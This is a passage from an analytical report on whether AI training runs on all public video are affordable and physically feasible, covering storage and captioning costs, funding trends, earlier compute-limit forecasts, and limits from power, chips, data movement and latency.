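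The comparison supports $20 billion as the right order of magnitude for the money a developer would have to commit. Buying the necessary H100s today would cost much more, while using a next-generation cluster that the developer already owned for other work could cost much less.

### The cost of handling the video

Storing video would cost far more than storing text, which takes up so little space that developers can almost ignore the cost. At a gigabyte an hour, 10¹³ seconds of high-definition video would take up about 2.8 billion gigabytes. Keeping it for a year would cost about $670 million at 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a typical list price for cloud storage. A developer could avoid most of that cost by encoding each video as it arrived and deleting the original, but would then have to collect the footage again to try a different encoding.

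Downloading that much in a year would take a steady connection of about 700 gigabits a second, which large data centres can provide. YouTube's restrictions would be a bigger obstacle than the bandwidth. Licences could cost far more than the transfer, since even one cent per minute of video would come to $1.7 billion.

Decoding, which turns compressed files back into frames, is relatively cheap. If one processor core can decode ten seconds of video every second and rents for 3 cents an hour, decoding the whole stock would cost about $8 million.

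Captioning all public video could cost about $250 million at late-2026 H100 rental prices. Nvidia's captioning model for Cosmos processed up to 5,904 tokens from each clip. A developer who split all public video into ten-second clips would have a trillion of them. Captioning them with a 10-billion-parameter model, at about 6,000 tokens per clip and two operations per parameter for each token, would take 2 × 10¹⁰ × 6 × 10¹⁵ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is almost as much as the compact fixed-size training run, because the captioning model, though a tenth the size of the one in training, processes about 27 times as many tokens per second of video.

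At the pace Nvidia gives for its Blackwell chips, a system would take about 47,000 hours to prepare all public video. At the B200 rent of $9.52 an hour per chip, that would cost $440 million if the system has 1,000 chips and $4.4 billion if it has 10,000.

In the compact fixed-size case, preparing the video could therefore cost more than the $270 million training run. In the compact compute-optimal case, preparation and a year of storage would add at most about 17% to the $30 billion cost of training. A developer that needed no captions and filtered only by length or view count could pay much less. Google could also pay much less, because it already stores YouTube's videos and has to decode them when users upload them.

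A company with 1% of the video would spend more on storing and preparing it than on training with the compact encoding. The compute-optimal training run would cost about $3 million at late-2026 rental prices. Storing the video for a year would cost $6.7 million, and preparing it at Nvidia's pace would cost between $4 million and $44 million.

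## Whether money will stop the growth of training runs

A compute-optimal run on all public video would cost about $30 billion at late-2026 rents, even in the compact encoding. That is roughly 30 times what Grok 4 would have cost at the same prices. Training runs could reach that size if their costs keep growing at the past rate, but some researchers expect developers to run short of money first. The argument has three steps:

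1. Training compute grows faster than the price of computation falls, so each generation of models costs more to train than the last.
2. Spending on one run cannot outgrow the revenue and investment behind it for ever.
3. When spending stops growing, training compute can grow only as fast as hardware improves.

### How long costs could keep rising

Training costs have risen as the argument requires. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by Epoch AI for Google DeepMind, finds that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. The number of FLOP that a dollar buys grows by a factor of only about 1.4 a year, so the cost of the largest runs should grow about threefold a year. Cottier and colleagues measured a factor of 2.4, or 3 excluding Google's chips. Hardware price-performance would have to improve far faster to keep costs from rising, and the price of renting chips rose in 2026.

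If the trend reported by Cottier and colleagues continued, the amortised cost of the largest training run would pass $233 billion in 2033. That is about 1% of US economic output in 2021, and the cost would pass the whole of that output about five years later. Growth at this rate must therefore end during the 2030s, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the hardware for the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will cost $200 billion if past trends continue.

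In the extreme case described in the third step, budgets stop growing altogether, and compute doubles about every two years instead of every five or six months. If budgets grew by 20% a year, compute would grow by a factor of 1.7 a year. A developer could also increase the compute used in the final run by training for longer or giving that run a larger share of its budget. Because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, models could improve faster than these growth rates suggest.

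### Earlier forecasts of a limit

Many early forecasts started from a trend that OpenAI published in May 2018. According to *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI pointed out that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing hardware, and thought it a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon.

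Four later studies looked for the point at which training would become too expensive: Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018); Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues' *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020); Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022); and Ben Cottier's Epoch AI study of training costs (2023).

| Forecast | Published | Assumption | Predicted limit |
|---|---|---|---|
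| Carey | July 2018 | Compute grows about tenfold a year | A private run of $20 billion by early 2023, a government run of $200 billion by mid-2024 |
| Thompson and colleagues | July 2020 | Compute rises with about the 14th power of performance in image recognition | About $100 billion to cut the error on one image test from 11.5% to 5% |
| Lohn and Musser | January 2022 | Compute doubles every 3.4 months | A run costing the whole of US GDP in June 2026 |
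| Cottier, simple extrapolation | January 2023 | Cost grows by a factor of 3.1 a year | $233 billion in 2032 |
| Cottier, best guess | January 2023 | Cost grows by a factor of 1.6 a year from 2025 | $233 billion in 2040 |

Carey started with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which he thought had cost about $10 million. After allowing for cheaper hardware, he projected that costs would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He set the limit on private spending at roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, and the limit on government spending at 1% of US GDP, similar to the cost of the Manhattan Project. He calculated that new hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by only three or four years.

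The trend ended within the time Carey allowed, but nobody had come near either limit. Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4, trained about five years later, took 2 × 10²⁵, which is about 125 times as much, whereas the trend implied an increase of about 145,000 times. GPT-4's amortised training cost was $40 million. The forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) argued that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published its analysis of it. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also describes slower growth from the start of the 2020s.

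Carey quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI telling a congressional hearing that he expected the trend to continue for another five years. This more optimistic forecast did worse. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* suggests a more pessimistic reading of the same data. If compute had grown faster than people realised, each unit had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was harder to sustain.

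Thompson and colleagues based their analysis on performance instead of past spending. They argue that, in theory, compute rises with the square of the data, as under the Chinchilla rule. The error falls at best with the square root of the data, so halving it takes four times the data and at least 16 times the compute. In practice, the compute needed was much greater. For image recognition, halving the error took roughly 16,000 times as much, as measured by hardware and training time.

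Object detection, in which a system finds and labels the things in a picture, provides a test of cost projections. Thompson and colleagues estimated that cutting the error on the MS COCO benchmark from 46.7% to 30% would cost about 10¹⁵ dollars, even on the milder of their two projections. In 2023 a system called Co-DETR reached an error of 34%. The same projection implied a cost of nearly $3 trillion for that result, far more than the whole field had spent. The projection failed because methods improved. Thompson and colleagues had said that researchers would have to find more efficient ones.

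Lohn and Musser, at CSET, priced the trend in compute at Google's rental rates. On that basis, the largest model would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion American fusion laboratory, by October 2022, and as much as the Apollo programme by October 2024. The Apollo comparison seems to contain an error, because they put the programme's yearly cost at 2.2% of GDP, while by Carey's figures NASA's entire budget peaked at about 0.55%. Correcting this brings the date forward by only about seven months, because the assumed growth is so fast.

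CSET expected the trend to break within two to three years, if it had not already, and was right. The trend implied a model of Grok 4's size around September 2022, and one about 900 times larger by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. But CSET also expected future progress to rely far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. Instead, compute and spending both kept growing several-fold a year. Extrapolating the fast trend to an absurd price showed that it had to end, but not how quickly costs would grow afterwards.

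Cottier based his forecast on costs. Simple extrapolation from his estimate for Google's Minerva gave 2032, with a 90% confidence interval of 2031 to 2036. He expected growth to slow, so his best guess was 2040, with an interval of 2033 to 2062. Costs have since exceeded the simple extrapolation, which implies about $100 million for the largest run of mid-2025. The later trend of Cottier and colleagues gives about $310 million. Part of the difference is that the 2023 study left out networking equipment. His best guess started from $380 million in 2025, which is close to the later trend. It is too early to tell whether growth will slow to the factor of 1.6 he assumed.

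### What companies can pay in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in October 2026 to prepare for selling shares to the public. The company's revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

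Revenue now covers nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs. Epoch AI reports that in late 2025 the company's optimistic projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion, before items such as interest and tax, on revenue of $4.5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent about $10 billion on compute and infrastructure and had an operating loss of $567 million. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) lists as a main cause $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. The company's net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104 billion, mostly from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar liabilities.

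Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion through 2045, almost all of it on computing. Spread evenly, that would be about $47 billion a year, not much more than the current rate of about $40 billion. But much of it may come due early, because Anthropic signed the contracts expecting rapid growth. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue must rise to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. At the end of June, Anthropic had more cash than any other non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway.

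The large cloud companies have more money. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts their capital spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, within 1% of its forecast. On the same trend, spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. This money pays for many kinds of buildings and equipment, which serve many customers. Capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in early 2023, growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The cost of the largest training runs has grown faster, so those runs have taken a rising share of the total.

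These sums are large enough for some of the video runs. One quarter of Anthropic's compute spending would pay for three fixed-size runs in the sampled-frame encoding, at late-2026 rents. The cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 would buy five of the $154 billion clusters needed for the compact compute-optimal run, but less than 4% of the cluster needed for the sampled-frame one.

### How much of the budget goes to one run

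Inference, meaning the running of finished models, reportedly accounted for 60% to 80% of large developers' spending and energy use, according to Epoch AI's report for Google DeepMind.

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including $5 billion for research and development and $2 billion for inference, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of another Epoch AI estimate. Most of the research compute probably went to experiments and unreleased models. A March 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* likewise found that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research compute.

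A developer could therefore make its largest training run bigger without increasing its total budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running all of them for four months at 40% of full speed would give about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 14 times Grok 4's training compute. OpenAI would have to stop serving customers to do this, so the practical limit is much lower.

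A single frontier training run used about 2.5% of the industry's installed AI computing capacity in 2025. Training compute has grown roughly twice as fast each year as installed capacity. If these trends continue, one run would need all of that capacity by about 2031.

### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov, whose 2025 forum post estimated the computing power of OpenAI's Abilene site, expects funding to hold back growth soon after 2028. In his comparison of the largest training systems of 2022, 2024 and 2026, speed rose about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Cost rose about 2.35-fold a year between 2024 and 2026, to between $22 billion and $28 billion for Abilene.

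At Nesov's growth rate of 2.35 times a year, the cost of a training system would rise from $25 billion in 2026 to about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considers the 2028 cost just about possible, but thinks nobody would pay the 2030 cost unless AI had become much more capable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives only $200 billion for 2030. A small difference in annual growth explains the gap, since the cost would reach about $200 billion by 2030 if it grew 1.7 times a year from the same starting point.

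Training compute would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If funding then stayed level, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Nesov's readers questioned the pace he assumed after 2028. One suggested that competition would cut Nvidia's profits and make chips cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60% reduction in the cost of a training system would save less than three years. The same reader estimated growth from the supply of chips instead, with production rising by a factor of 1.3 a year and performance per unit of chip area by 1.2, for a combined factor of about 1.56. Nesov reached a similar figure by assuming investment would grow 10% a year, and moved his date to about 2045.

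Another reader thought the slowdown could be worse than Nesov suggested. Chip makers pay for research out of their sales, so hardware might improve more slowly if spending on AI chips stopped growing.

How far funding can grow depends on revenue. Nesov reasons that a large technology company earns on the order of $100 billion a year from a product that nearly everyone finds mildly useful. He thinks the leading AI companies might settle at a similar revenue if AI models did not get much better. That could pay for a new training system every two years, with about $140 billion for hardware and $60 billion for buildings and other infrastructure.

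Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If it kept growing at even half that quarter's rate, it would pass $100 billion a year in early 2027, before the slowdown Nesov predicts, so his estimate of what a moderately useful AI product can earn may be too low. He accepts that much more capable models would justify a comparison with the tens of trillions of dollars the world pays in wages each year.

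### Epoch AI's case for continued growth

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats the comparison between developers' revenue and the cost of the largest training runs as central. Revenue had been growing about threefold a year, slightly faster than the cost of those runs. If that trend continued, revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, by which time the hardware for the largest runs would cost about as much. Investors could look at the revenue from each generation of models before paying for the next.

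If AI raised productivity across the economy, it would eventually be worth trillions of dollars. The report cites an economic model which assumes that a large enough training run can automate all work, and finds that the best level of AI investment quickly rises to more than 10% of world output. Because the model assumes such a run is possible, it isn't evidence that investors should expect one, but it does show why there may be no fixed limit on what they would rationally pay.

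The case for growth is stronger up to 2028 than afterwards, because AI developers and chip makers were already planning the next generation of clusters when Epoch AI wrote the report. Epoch AI considers investment the largest uncertainty after 2028 and says a slowdown would be plausible if models stopped improving much. Companies would then spend less on training and concentrate on selling existing abilities cheaply.

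Epoch AI has described two other reasons for caution. In early 2026, it noted that revenue growth as fast as that of the leading AI companies often slows as companies get bigger. Larger investments also take longer. It estimates that buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, while building a data centre or power plant for $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years. If investors waited for results from one system before ordering the next, these delays alone would slow the growth of training compute, even with plenty of money available.

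### Whether more training is worth paying for

Investors will pay for larger runs only if the resulting models are sufficiently better, and developers have already begun to use compute in other ways. Pretraining, the next-token training whose compute the 6ND formula estimates, once used nearly all of a model's training compute. Since 2024, developers have added much more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also let the finished model reason for longer before it answers, which increases inference compute.

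Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. OpenAI apparently got more from additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it expected to get from another large pretraining run. A developer can therefore release a better model without a larger training run, and OpenAI did not necessarily lack the money for one.

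Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for pretraining in the long run. In October 2025 he compared charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics test, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He estimates that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute, and about a million times more to match the gain from a full GPT generation, or about 100 times more pretraining compute.

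Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because it started so small. When it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. Ord expected a small slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027.

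His estimates come from a few tests, mostly of mathematics, and OpenAI's original charts had no numbers on the compute axis. A better training method could also change the relationship between compute and performance. But once reinforcement learning is a large part of training, any further increase in it is expensive, whatever the exact slope of that relationship.

If Ord is right, developers will put more of their money into inference. Customers pay for inference as they use it, so spending on it can grow with revenue even if nobody wants to finance a larger training run. Total spending on AI could then keep rising after the growth of training runs slows.

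Epoch AI expects spending on training and inference to grow together, because a better-trained model needs less inference to give equally good results. In the report's example, a developer that uses 100 units of compute for inference and one for training could get the same results with ten units of each, cutting the total from 101 to 20. Neglecting training would therefore waste compute, as long as training can still substitute for inference.

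### Signs of a slowdown in 2026

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter of 2026. It had been 132% in the first quarter and 144% in the second, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026). Growth of 47% a quarter is still almost fivefold a year, about twice the growth rate of the largest runs' costs, but the slowdown could be an early sign that demand is levelling off.

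Spending on compute has not slowed in the same way. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, about as much as it now spends every four days.

The total computing power of new AI chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Epoch AI considers a large acceleration unlikely without dramatic economic changes, since the world already spends nearly $1 trillion a year on equipment for AI. If training runs keep growing by a factor of 4 or 5 a year, developers will have to divert chips from other uses.

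Those other uses are growing too. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for inference was rising much faster than the capacity to supply it. A developer short of chips has to choose between serving paying customers now and training a better model for later. Its spending on compute could therefore quadruple in a year while its largest training run stayed the same size.

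## Power, chips and communication limits on the size of a run

Even a developer with unlimited money would need electricity, chips and fast enough links between the chips. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030, examining four possible limits separately: power, chip production, data, and latency (the unavoidable delays within a run). For power and chips, it projected total supply from the plans of utilities and manufacturers, estimated the share one developer could get, and converted that share into FLOP for a run lasting two to nine months. Most inputs were uncertain, so it gave each one a range and simulated many combinations.

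The analysis concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 400 times that of Grok 4. Power was the tightest limit, followed by chips.

| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
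| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

### Power

An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts with its share of the servers, network and cooling. The 16,000 chips that trained Llama 3.1 therefore needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP takes 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1, but Epoch AI expected it to need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts. It assumed that chips would be four times as efficient by 2030, that 8-bit arithmetic would halve the energy used, and that the run would last three times as long, which lowers the power needed at any one time.

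Few single sites could supply 6 gigawatts, so the analysis also covers training across several. American data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024. At 15% growth a year, they would have 90 by 2030, and other kinds of computing would need 60 of those. If the leading developer had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and used 80% of its share for training, it could train a model with about 8 gigawatts.

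The distance between data centres limits the size of a run less than the capacity of the links between them. Data centres that share a run have to combine their results after every batch, the data for one training step. On an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, the signals take about 110 milliseconds. That would allow 240 million batches in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP with batches of 60 million tokens. Epoch AI expected developers to be able to install enough link capacity for runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

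Developers can buy more power, but getting it takes time. A developer can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, and paying for all the generation would add only about 20% to the cost of H100 hardware. But new transmission lines take about ten years, and the average wait to connect a new American plant to the grid was recently five years.

By 2026 the largest sites had reached the bottom of the range projected for 2030. Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would pass 5 gigawatts in 2028. AI computing worldwide now draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as the 2024 analysis projected for American AI data centres in 2030.

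Some developers have used power from outside the grid to build quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* notes that xAI's Colossus relied on mobile generators because the local grid couldn't supply enough power. Epoch AI also expects developers to spread more of their large workloads across several data centres.

Computing capacity at the largest site has grown even faster than power, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI. The two rates imply that computing speed per watt at the largest site rises by about 40% a year, compared with the 28% assumed in the 2024 analysis. In the June 2026 projections, Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and Meta's Hyperion site 3.7 million by January 2028. Construction delays could push Hyperion's date back.

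### Chips

The 2024 analysis found shortages in two specialised steps of production, the packaging that joins a processor to its memory and the manufacture of the memory itself. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, had plenty of capacity for the processors, since the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of one of its advanced production lines. Epoch AI estimated that a developer could have 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If TSMC made only AI chips on its most advanced lines, the limit would rise to between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

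That forecast assumed that the number of chips made each year would grow by 30% to 100% and that each new chip would be about 44% faster than the previous year's. New computing power would therefore grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. Since 2024 it has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, in the upper half of that range. Epoch AI sees possible signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips ship in large numbers.

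Google's chips have become a large part of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. That is at least as much computing power as all the H100s expected to ship in 2024.

A single developer may have a smaller share of all AI chips than the 10% to 40% assumed in the forecast. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, an average of at most 10% each. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 still looks possible, but Google or another company with its own large stock of chips is better placed to attempt it.

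### Moving data

Having enough chips is not sufficient, because they also have to work together. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled the main ways of dividing the work:

- With data parallelism, groups of chips hold copies of the model and process different parts of the batch. They combine their results once per batch.
- With pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass their results along.
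- With tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculation within a layer and exchange results after every one or two steps.
- With expert parallelism, which works only for mixture-of-experts models, chips hold different parts of each layer and the model sends each token to the right one.

Most of the arithmetic is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. To avoid waiting for data, it has to use each number many times, which requires matrices of roughly 900 rows and columns. Halving both dimensions cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so a chip multiplying small matrices spends much of its time waiting for data.

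Under the Chinchilla rule, compute grows with the square of model size, so the number of chips has to grow just as fast if the run is to take the same time. But the work in one layer for one batch grows more slowly, roughly in proportion to model size, so developers have to give each chip a smaller piece of it.

In the model, the limit for a three-month run on H100s in servers of eight is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Above that, the chips' useful speed falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain, and moving data soon takes longer than calculating with it. The limit for the older A100 is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100 improved on the A100's arithmetic speed more than on its memory and network.

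A buyer with enough money could exceed this limit by using the chips less efficiently. When the links are the bottleneck, ten times as many chips give roughly five times the total speed. The limit could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because small errors in the inputs change the result a lot. The model also leaves out chip failures, which are common in large clusters.

### The latency limit

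Latency sets a firmer limit, because extra chips don't shorten the delays. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives an example with 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a three-month run:

1. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, including the time to start the calculation and exchange results, which makes 36 microseconds per layer.
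2. The layers have to run in order, so 120 of them take 4.3 milliseconds per batch.
3. The batches also have to run in order, because each one starts from the parameters that the last one adjusted. Three months is 7.9 million seconds, enough for 1.8 billion batches.
4. At 4 million tokens each, those batches contain about 7.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
5. With 20 tokens per parameter, the model has about 370 trillion parameters and needs 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI rounds these figures to 400 trillion and 2 × 10³¹.

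The earlier range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP comes from the same reasoning with different inputs. Epoch AI allowed runs of up to nine months and started from a batch size of 60 million tokens, the rumoured figure for GPT-4. Both choices raise the limit, but Epoch AI also counted more multiplications per layer and assumed longer delays between servers, which lower it.

### Ways to raise the limits

The largest compute-optimal run grows with the square of both the batch size and the run's length. Doubling the batch size would allow four times the compute, and so would training for six months instead of three. Developers rarely train for longer than six months, because newer chips and methods would make the model outdated by the time it was finished.

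Larger batches stop helping at some point. A batch gives an estimate of how to adjust the parameters, and more tokens make the estimate less noisy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from McCandlish and colleagues (2018):

improvement per step = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + b₀/b),

where b is the batch size and b₀ measures the noise. When b equals b₀, a step achieves half the maximum improvement. Doubling the batch from there raises it only to two-thirds, for twice the compute. The point at which returns start to fall quickly is the critical batch size.

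Researchers disagree about how fast the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it rises as the model's avoidable error falls, roughly with the cube root of model size. Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a formula with faster growth, which Epoch AI calculates would raise the data movement limit to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A still steeper formula from DeepSeek raises the limit to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. The limit varies by a factor of more than 100,000 depending on which of these formulas is used.

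Better hardware would help less unless several parts improved together. The next table shows the largest efficient three-month run with H100s under different assumptions.

| Network | Data movement limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Servers of eight, with slower links between them | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Same links, all delays cut to a tenth | 10²⁹ |
| All chips linked as fast as those within a server | 4 × 10²⁹ |
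| Fast links everywhere and delays cut to a tenth | 5 × 10³¹ |

Nvidia now sells racks that link 72 chips at high speed, which is a step towards the third row. The chips in these racks are also faster than the H100, so they need more data per second. Cutting latency to a tenth is harder, and is perhaps the most that current technology could achieve. Latency has improved more slowly than any other important measure of chip performance since 2017.

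A model with fewer layers would have fewer steps to run in order, so halving the number of layers would allow four times the compute, as would doubling the batch. In some experiments, removing up to half the middle layers of a trained model reduced performance only slightly, but there is little research on training large models that are wide and shallow from the start. A developer could also train a larger model on fewer tokens, but would get a worse result for the same compute.

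### Where the video runs fall

The table compares the video runs with the 2030 estimate. The last column gives the shortest training time that latency would allow with 100 layers and batches of 4 million tokens, however many chips the developer had.

| Encoding | Model | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 2030 estimate | Shortest possible run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | Fixed-size | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 0.0007 | 2 days |
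| Sampled-frame | Fixed-size | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 0.008 | 27 days |
| Pixel-level | Fixed-size | 6 × 10²⁹ | 3 | 29 years |
| Compact | Compute-optimal | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 0.08 | 2 days |
| Sampled-frame | Compute-optimal | 2 × 10³⁰ | 10 | 27 days |
| Pixel-level | Compute-optimal | 3 × 10³⁵ | 1.5 million | 29 years |

The compact compute-optimal run fits within all the limits but is close to the data movement limit. If Hyperion reaches its planned size in January 2028, it could finish the run alone in about four months at 40% of full speed. With soundtracks included, the run would exceed the data movement limit for H100s but stay below the 2030 estimate.

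The sampled-frame compute-optimal run is ten times larger than the 2030 estimate. Even with the efficiency expected for 2030 and a nine-month run, it would need about 45 gigawatts, the top of the range of power for a run spread across many sites. It also exceeds the data movement limit by a factor of 100, though latency alone would not prevent it.

No plausible improvement would make the pixel-level compute-optimal run possible. On H100s running at 40% of full speed, it would use as much electricity as America's 1,200 gigawatts of power stations could generate in about 34,000 years.

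### Small models and very many tokens

The shortest possible training time is the same for both model sizes because it depends on the number of batches, and both models train on the same number of tokens. A smaller model needs less arithmetic but the same number of sequential steps. In three months, a 100-billion-parameter model with 100 layers could process at most 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens in batches of 4 million. That takes only 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so a small model reaches the latency limit with far less compute than a compute-optimal one.

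A small model also has less work to divide among chips. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's equations, the number of chips a run can keep busy is proportional to batch size × parameters ÷ layers. With batches of 4 million tokens, the fixed-size model could keep only about 20,000 H100s busy. At full speed, they would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, which is barely enough for the compact run and a tenth of what the sampled-frame run needs.

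Batches of 60 million tokens would raise the total to 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for both. Using the whole Abilene system, which has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, would require batches of more than 200 million tokens, or somewhat smaller ones if its faster links helped. The estimate of three and a half days for the compact run on that system is therefore optimistic.

Whether a small model can use such large batches depends on what determines the critical batch size. If it depends on the model's error, the critical batch size should stop growing once the model is too small to reduce the error further. If it depends on the amount of data, as in the formula from Zhang and colleagues, it keeps growing as data is added. That formula gives a critical batch size of about 100 million tokens for the compact encoding and 5 billion for the pixel-level one.

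Batches of 5 billion tokens would cut the shortest possible pixel-level run from 29 years to about eight days. But the fixed-size model could keep only enough chips busy to perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in three months, a third of what the run needs. The result also relies on extrapolating the formula to far more data than any known training run has used.

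## How long until such a run is affordable

A run that nobody can afford now may become affordable later, because a dollar tends to buy more computation each year and developers' budgets grow. Suppose that price-performance, the number of FLOP one dollar buys, improves by a factor of p each year, and that the budget for one run grows by a factor of b. After t years the price has fallen by a factor of pᵗ and the budget has risen by a factor of bᵗ. They meet when

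t = ln(cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln(p × b),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

At $2 per H100-hour, the compute-optimal run in the sampled-frame encoding would cost $2.8 trillion. That is 140 times a generous budget of $20 billion for one run, which is about half of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI assumed that chips become 44% faster and 10% more expensive each year, so the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of p = 1.44 ÷ 1.10 = 1.31 per year. If the budget stays at $20 billion, the run becomes affordable in ln 140 ÷ ln 1.31, or about 18 years.

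If the budget also grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, as the cost of the largest runs has since 2016, the wait is only 4.3 years. By then computation would cost about a third as much as it does now, but the run would still cost about $870 billion, 44 times the starting budget.

Rental prices in late 2026 are about 50% higher than $2 an hour. Starting from those prices would add a year and a half to the first answer and four months to the second.

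### How fast computation gets cheaper

The performance per dollar of AI chips has recently improved faster than 31% a year. Epoch AI combined quarterly sales of 24 kinds of AI chip with their speeds and prices, and found that average performance per dollar spent rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%).

Performance per dollar improved unevenly, rising only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years of data that include one big generational change are a weak basis for a forecast of ten or twenty years. But a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, or close to 49% more a year over nine years.

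Older estimates of growth in price-performance are lower. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that it doubled every 2.46 years for all graphics chips and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning, or grew about 33% and 40% a year.

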